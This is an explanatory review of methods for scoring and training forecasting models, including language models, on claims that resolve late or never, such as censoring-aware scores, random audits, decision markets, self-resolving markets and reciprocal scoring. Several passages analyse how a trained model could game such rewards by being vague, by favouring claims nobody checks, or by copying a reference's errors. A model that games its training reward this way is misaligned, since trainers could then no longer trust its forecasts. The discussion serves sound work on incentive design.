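*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated 10,000 products that fail after six months on average. The best forecaster predicted the failure times as well as the available information allowed. Another had the same information but predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only the failed products, the forecaster that predicted too early had the lowest average error, 0.237 compared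 with 0.315 for the best forecaster. When they scored all 10,000 products at six months and gave credit for expecting products to last, the best forecaster came first on both scores they tried.

Mantic's model already makes the kind of forecast this requires, using weighted scenarios. Suppose a question has been open for three months. One attempt gave a weight of 0.4 to a fast scenario, with a 0.9 chance that the event would have happened by now, and 0.6 to a slow scenario, with a 0.1 chance. The combined chance is 0.42. A second attempt used the same scenarios but gave the fast one a weight of only 0.1, for a combined chance of 0.18. The event hasn't happened, so the Brier scores for "Has it happened by now?" are 0.176 and 0.032, and training would favour the second attempt.

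That shorter question has an answer on the collection date for every event the trainer can check, even if its deadline hasn't passed. The trainer must ask it about events that have already happened too, or the model will learn that nothing happens early. The Brier score may also suit training better than the log score, since Thinking Machines reports that Mantic found it more stable.

*Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) instead trains a language model on medical data to predict which of two patients will have an event first. If one patient had the event after three months and another was still free of it after twelve, the order is certain even though the second patient's date is unknown. The method outperformed several standard survival models, but knowing the order doesn't give a forecaster the probability they need.

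All these methods assume that, given the recorded features, when observation ends is unrelated to when the event would happen. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this condition a forecaster does best by stating the true probabilities. Claims often satisfy this assumption better than the one behind weighting, because a trainer's collection date is unrelated to when a company goes bankrupt.

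People may open a market because an event already looks close. *Whether Is Not When* dates 208 unexpected geopolitical events. For 76 of them, the most heavily traded market that the event resolved as yes had opened less than a week before the event. A risk estimated from the first week of such markets would be too high for the following months. The trainer also has to know that an event hasn't happened, and finding no report of it isn't enough.

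The most serious limit is that the data give no information about what happens after the longest period of observation. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores identify the right forecast only up to that point. In the example above, the five-year estimate of 30%, made after one year, depends on the risk staying constant. If the yearly risk fell to 1% after the first year, the chance over five years would be 11%, and if it doubled, the chance would be 49%. Both possibilities are consistent with the first year's data. If the trainer has older questions of the same kind, they could fill in the later years.

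### Whether an event happens, and when

A low count of early events can mean that few of the events will ever happen, or that most of those that will happen are still to come. If 6.9% of events happen in the first year, the five-year total could be 30%, with 23% of those events in the first year, or only 10%, with 69% of them in the first year. After one year the data can't distinguish these cases, so the trainer needs to know something about timing.

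*Whether Is Not When* measures how much Polymarket's traders know about whether and when events will happen. When several markets cover the same event with different deadlines, their prices form one forecast of its date. A week before the United States struck Iran, traders put the chance of a strike at 0.20 by February 28, 0.63 by March 31 and 0.75 by December 31. This implies a 0.27 chance (0.20/0.75) that a strike would come by the end of February, if one came by the end of the year. The log score of such a forecast splits exactly into a part for whether the event happened and a part for when.

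Across 282 such groups of markets, only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. Prices predicted whether an event would happen with a 28% lower log loss than a forecast based on how often similar events happen. They predicted when it would happen only 9% better than a rule that gives every day the same probability, and given the uncertainty, the real advantage could be zero. Most of the timing information came on days when prices already implied that the event was more likely than not.

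The markets covered only 45 separate conflicts and similar stories, so other subjects may be more predictable. But for events like these, forecasts of timing are unlikely to be good enough to turn early results into reliable estimates of what will eventually happen. A model can learn a lot about the period already observed from questions that are still open, but what it learns about later years depends mostly on the assumed pattern of risk.

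Scoring a whole group of markets as one forecast also keeps trainers from counting a single event, such as the strike on Iran, 18 times.

### Choosing which outcomes to learn

The methods so far use whatever outcomes the data include. In online learning, the system keeps making decisions and can make some of them to gain information. Suppose a lender gains 0.2 when a borrower repays and loses 0.8 when one defaults. A new group of applicants might repay 90% of the time or 60%, and the lender thinks the two equally likely. The next loan has an expected loss of 0.05, so a lender who thinks only about that loan will refuse it, and will refuse every later applicant in the group for the same reason.

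A lender who makes 20 trial loans expects to lose 1 in total but will probably learn which kind of group it is lending to. If the group is the good kind, the next 1,000 loans will earn about 100.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best policy for a lender whose applicants all look alike. The lender should be lenient at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate, because the earlier it sees an outcome, the more later decisions that outcome can improve. If the lender values future gains as much as present ones, it should never stop lending entirely. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants with recorded features. When applicants fall into a limited number of kinds, the best approach is to run a separate policy for each.

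A trainer who accepts only one-day claims is like a lender who refuses a whole group of applicants. However long the system runs, the trainer will never learn how the model does on claims about next year. The trainer could set aside part of each day's questions for longer horizons, and try again to resolve some questions whose first lookup failed. Choosing these at random would give every kind of claim some chance of an observed outcome, a condition called positivity that weighting requires.

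Training differs from lending mainly in how long outcomes take to arrive. In Wei's model, the lender sees the outcome of one loan before deciding on the next. A trainer who wants to know in 2036 how often a model's ten-year claims come true has to store those claims, with their probabilities, in 2026.

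## How can claims that never resolve be given a score?

Some unresolved claims could be settled now with enough money or effort. Given an afternoon, a person could probably settle many of the questions that *FutureWorld*'s lookup programs fail to settle each day. A trainer can pay to settle a small random sample of such claims. Only time can settle others, such as the claim about Japan's population in 2036, so the trainer needs a substitute for their outcomes.

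### Random audits

In a random audit, a trainer picks a few claims at random and pays investigators to settle them. The trainer sets each claim's chance of an audit in advance and divides each audited claim's score by that chance. All other claims score zero.

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 claims and can audit only 200, chosen at random. Each claim has a 2% chance of being audited, so each audited claim stands for 50 claims. If 60 of the 200 are true, the trainer can estimate that 30% of all 10,000 are true, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Auditing 800 claims would halve the margin.

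This is inverse-probability weighting, except that the trainer sets the probabilities instead of estimating them. A lottery can't favour true claims over false ones, so r₁ equals r₀ and the best-scoring probability is the correct one.

Audits also remove the reward for choosing claims that nobody is likely to check. If a claim would score s and has a chance a of being audited, dividing its audited score by a gives an expected score of a × (s/a) + (1 − a) × 0 = s, so the chance of an audit cancels out. In the earlier baseline-scoring example, a model earned an average of 0.04 on a claim that always resolved but only 0.008 on one that resolved one time in five. If a lottery decided which claims resolved and the trainer divided the second claim's score by 0.2, the model would average 0.04 on both.

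Even without the division, an honest probability would score best on any given claim. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule stays proper when multiplied by a constant, such as the chance of a check. Researchers could therefore reward honest forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate even if they can afford to repeat only one. The division matters when the chance of a check differs between claims, because it lets a trainer check cheap claims more often than expensive ones without teaching the model to prefer either kind.

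The method fails if investigators can't settle the claims they draw for audit. Dropping those claims would bring back the selection bias, and a model could again gain by being vague. But an audit separates claims that nobody examined from claims that someone examined thoroughly and couldn't settle. The trainer can give the claims that couldn't be settled the default score of −0.25, which never rewards vagueness, and then divide that score by the chance of an audit.

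Audits alone are a poor source of training data. A claim with a Brier penalty of 0.21 would score zero 49 times out of 50 and −10.5 the other time, so the rewards would be very noisy. 200 audits also provide only 200 outcomes, however large the weights, and most of the forecasting systems described earlier trained on thousands.

Audits are better used to correct the labels from claims that resolve without them. Suppose a program that reads the news resolves 5,800 of the 10,000 claims, 1,800 as true and 4,000 as false, so a model trained on them learns a probability of 0.31. Investigators then settle 200 of the other 4,200, drawn at random, and find that ten are true. This suggests that about 210 of the 4,200 are true, which makes 20% of all 10,000 claims true. True claims were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to resolve as false ones. With so few audits, the ratio could be from about 1.6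 to 1.9, but dividing the learned odds by any number in that range gives a probability between 0.19 and 0.22, which is much better than 0.31.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses the use of audits in classes where students grade each other's essays. A teaching assistant regrades a random few and rewards students for matching the assistant's grade, while students get a fixed reward for grading the rest. Suppose careful grading raises a student's expected reward on a checked essay from 0.3 to 0.8, and the extra effort is as unwelcome as losing 0.05 of reward. The student then does better by grading carefully whenever the chance of a check is above 0.05/0.5, or 10%, whatever the other students do. The researchers had earlier run such a system in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

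### Decision markets

In a decision market, forecasters predict what would happen under each of several options, and their predictions are used to choose one. The outcome is then observed only for the chosen option, just as outcomes are observed only for defendants who are released.

Suppose a company will run one of two advertising campaigns, A or B, and the market currently gives each a 0.5 chance of success. A forecaster believes that A has a 0.6 chance and B only 0.1. The company picks whichever campaign has the higher forecast, then rewards the forecaster for improving on the market's Brier score. Honest forecasts lead the company to choose A and earn the forecaster (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 on average. If the forecaster instead gives A a 0.05 chance and reports B honestly, the company chooses B and the forecaster earns an average of (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16. The false forecast for A does not lower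 the forecaster's reward because nobody sees how A would have done.

The remedy, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains, is for the company to choose by a lottery in which every option has some chance, then divide the score by the chance of the option it picks. If A has a 0.9 chance and B has 0.1, honest forecasts earn 0.9 × 0.01/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.16/0.1 = 0.17 on average. The chances cancel, so forecasters don't need to know them, provided that none is zero. Lying about A now hurts a forecaster's score more than it helps, because the company might run A and find out. Wang and Pfeiffer also work out a version in which people trade tokens. A token on an option with a 5% chance pays $20 instead of $1 if the company picks that option and the predicted outcome happens.

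*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that the company must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse. In the example, the lottery lowers the chance of a successful campaign from 0.6 to 0.55. A company might accept this loss to get honest forecasts about advertising, but no court would release defendants by lottery if every judge thought them dangerous. The paper proposes asking for forecasts of something observable that is related to the options' consequences, so that the company can always choose the best option.

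### Markets that settle themselves

A forecast of Japan's population in 2036 can't be checked before then, even if a lottery selects it. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) score forecasts against the forecast of someone who knows more, rather than against the outcome.

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of ending. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, according to the log score. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5 and you move it to 0.7. If the final forecast is 0.8, you earn 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17. If it is 0.4, you lose about 0.17.

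The final forecaster has seen everyone's forecasts, including yours. If your forecast is 0.7 and you expect that better-informed person's forecast to be higher, you should already have raised yours. Your best guess at the final forecast is therefore your own belief.

This argument breaks down if you can influence the final forecaster. Two people who agree on 0.9 earn more than two who agree on 0.7 (0.37 against 0.08, starting from 0.5), so you might exaggerate and hope that later forecasters follow. The flat fees prevent this because nobody's pay depends on a forecaster who comes soon after them. By the time the final forecaster reports, other people's information has diluted any exaggeration. The paper gives a formula for how many people must come in between. If each person's private clue points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the gap between your belief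 and the final forecast you expect below one percentage point. If the clues are right 80% of the time, 21 are enough.

The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have clues that are independent once the truth is given. Language models trained on much the same text and searching the same websites probably wouldn't have independent clues in this sense. If 45 of them read the same mistaken article, the final forecast would be confident and wrong, and the market would reward those that had moved towards it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested none of this on people, and call such tests the most important next step.

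### Predicting what other skilled forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes and tests a simpler method. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

With this method, forecasters can be paid within days, even for a question about the next century. This also removes the problem that nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for such questions, where feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

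The researchers first tested whether the method reduces accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. On a scale where lower is better, the median person scored −0.53 when rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 when rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 in the control group. The first two scores are statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which also took into account people's stated uncertainty, those rewarded for accuracy did somewhat better (−0.61 against −0.51).

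Lehmann points out that this differs slightly from the method the paper proposes. The participants had to match experts more skilled than themselves, and probably assumed the experts would be close to the truth. Two groups of equal skill might behave differently. The test shows that people work about as hard to match a panel they respect as they do to match the outcome.

For the second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, assuming either no change of policy or one of 13 hypothetical policies. Each policy's predicted effect was the difference between its forecast and the no-change forecast. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both the forecasters and later research put bans on gatherings of more than 50 people among the least effective measures. But the forecasters thought a three-week stay-at-home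 order would save more lives than any other single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

The forecasts of deaths could later be checked. In August 2020 the median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year and about 110,000 for 2021. The real figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who predicted 379,000 would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000. The scoring method probably didn't cause the error, since other projections made that autumn gave similar numbers for 2020. But it gave forecasters no reason to correct the error, and the close agreement between the teams gave no sign of it.

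### Combining short-term proxies

Economists often need to know a policy's effect over ten years when they have only one year of data. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to combine several early results into an index that predicts the long-term result.

For example, a forecaster might claim that a childcare subsidy will raise the number of births over ten years. Suppose older records show that women who have a child within a year have, on average, 0.6 more children after ten years than similar women who don't. In a trial of the subsidy, the share of women who have a child within a year rises from 10% to 12%. The index then predicts 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 more children per woman, or 12 per 1,000 women, after ten years. A real index would add other early results, such as whether mothers had returned to work. A trainer could score a ten-year forecast against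 this estimate after one year instead of ten.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions the method needs. First, the subsidy must go to a random selection of people, or at least to people who resemble those who don't get it. Second, the link between the early results and the ten-year outcome must be the same in the trial as in the older records. Third, once the analyst knows the early results and people's recorded features, knowing who got the subsidy must not improve the prediction of the ten-year outcome, which means the subsidy can affect that outcome only through the early results.

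That last condition could easily fail here. If the subsidy only persuades couples to have children sooner, the women who had a child early because of it will have fewer later. The index would still predict 12 more children per 1,000 women, even though the true long-run effect would be zero.

An index can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to a website could increase short-term use but drive people away in the long run. If the most interested users have always both clicked more and stayed longer, more clicks will predict longer stays in old data. An irritating feature that forces people to click more would then look like an improvement.

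The index has done well where researchers could check it. In a randomized job programme for welfare recipients in California, Athey and colleagues estimated the effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters. Their standard errors were 35% smaller than when they used the nine-year data directly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with the revenue a company earned over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. Early results were useful only when the researchers combined them to predict the later outcome, since a policy that just maximized revenue over the first one to six months did no better than the company's existing policy.

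*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports less favorable results from 200 experiments at Netflix, where "long term" meant only two months. The index and the two-month results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect. But about 79% of the two-month results weren't significant, so always answering "no clear effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time. Of the changes that would have been approved using the index, the two-month results confirmed 79%. The index found only 65% of the changes that would have been approved using the two-month results.

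The method needs past cases in which both the early and the late results are known. It might work for ten-year claims about employment or company survival, where records go back decades. No such records exist for the long-term effects of a new technology.

### Expert judgement as the label

When a claim will never resolve, a trainer can ask experts what they think the outcome would have been. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses experts' decisions as labels wherever the experts agree, even if an outcome exists, and recorded outcomes everywhere else.

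Agreement among experts is hard to measure when only one expert has seen each case, as in most hospital or court records. The researchers train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then examine which past decisions its confident predictions depend on. If a prediction depends on decisions by many experts, they probably agree about such cases, but if it depends on only one or two experts, it may just reflect their habits.

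The researchers again used calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where the recorded outcome was placement outside the home. But a child can be in danger without being removed. Workers consistently treated some cases as high-risk that a model trained on placements rated lower. Adding the workers' judgement made the model better at identifying these cases. The same approach might help with the claim that artificial intelligence will make working lives more meaningful, since any measurable outcome would capture only part of what people mean by that. But the researchers warn that experts can agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that no one can tell from the data alone whether this has happened.

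*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses experts' guesses about people who fell into a coma after their hearts stopped. Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors withdrew life support or something else, such as organ failure, ended the chance of recovery. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

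The researchers then trained models that gave different weights to the experts' guesses. The table shows how well each model predicted the known outcomes and how far its probabilities were from the experts' for the other patients.

| Model | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Decision trees, experts' average used as the label | 0.173 | 0.164 |
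| Neural network, moderate weight on experts | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, heavy weight on experts | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The more closely a model matched the experts, the worse it did on the patients whose outcomes were known. About 68% of those patients recovered, so always answering 0.68 would have scored 0.218, better than either neural network that used the experts' guesses. This was partly because those two networks also counted each known bad outcome 8 or 32 times. The decision trees, which used the guesses as ordinary labels, lost much less accuracy.

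Nobody can say which model is right about the other 1,429 patients. The model trained only on known outcomes made much more optimistic predictions than the experts did, possibly because it was trained on patients healthy enough for doctors to keep treating. But the experts may share the pessimism that leads doctors to withdraw treatment.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Critics object that these methods reward agreement with a reference, so they don't penalize an error that the forecaster and the reference share. People may also agree on something irrelevant. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, could agree closely without any effort by all giving high marks to long ones. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a method that uses only people's reports, without prior information about how their knowledge is related, cannot guarantee that honest effort is everyone's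 most rewarding strategy.

The researchers also show that rewarding agreement can make checks less effective. If the whole class grades by length, a student who reads carefully loses the reward for agreeing with the others, so the checks have to make up for both that loss and the effort of reading. If unchecked essays earn a fixed reward instead, the checks only have to make up for the effort. The fixed reward needed no more checks than any of the agreement-based methods the researchers examined.

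*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) replies that this result follows from its assumptions. If careful grading takes no effort, any chance of a check, however small, is enough to make everyone honest, so paying for agreement can't reduce the number of checks any further. But the paper accepts that people often have access to easy, irrelevant signals, and that the criticism may be strong.

Defenders of the methods argue more generally that if you think the reference is better informed than you are, your best guess at its answer is also your best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues therefore recruit only people with good track records. In their theory, if everyone knows that at least one person in the tournament will do the research properly, nobody gains by agreeing on a lazy answer. Srinivasan and colleagues add that in their market, people who all repeat the same number earn nothing, because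 none of them has improved the forecast. The alternative is often no reward for accuracy, and the control group in the 2021 experiment did clearly worse.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the argument. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers without an outcome and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. In one experiment, people playing a simple repeated game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people on a flat fee were more honest. However, the game made coordination unusually easy, and telling the truth took no work. In many other studies, the researchers told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. This made answers more honest, but it only shows the effect of telling people that honesty pays, not whether the method itself works.

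These results may be too optimistic for language models. A person who predicts a panel's answers once, without feedback, can't know which way the panel is wrong, but a model gets feedback thousands of times during training. A model rewarded for matching the superforecasters in the existential-risk tournament would learn to underestimate AI progress as they did, even if its own evidence pointed the other way.

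Scoring against a reference also penalizes anyone who knows more than the people who supplied it. Lehmann gives the example of two people who are rewarded if they describe a picture the same way. One of them recognizes an Iberian lynx but does better to write "lynx", because the other probably won't know the species. The same happens with probabilities. If you have good reason to believe 0.9 and expect the other group's median to be 0.6, you can expect a squared error of 0.09 for honestly reporting 0.9 and none for reporting 0.6.

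Karger and colleagues reply that information rarely stays private in large teams. Suppose you have found a useful article in a foreign language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it makes sense to use what you know. But if each has a 1% chance, the whole team will miss it 61% of the time. Even if one person finds the article, they have to convince enough teammates to move the median.

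Self-resolving markets handle private knowledge better, because later forecasters see your forecast of 0.9 and can take it into account. But they see only the number, so it will influence them only if they trust that you have a good reason for it. A language model that had become better than every available reference would lose reward each time it was right and the reference was wrong, and training would reduce its accuracy towards the reference's.
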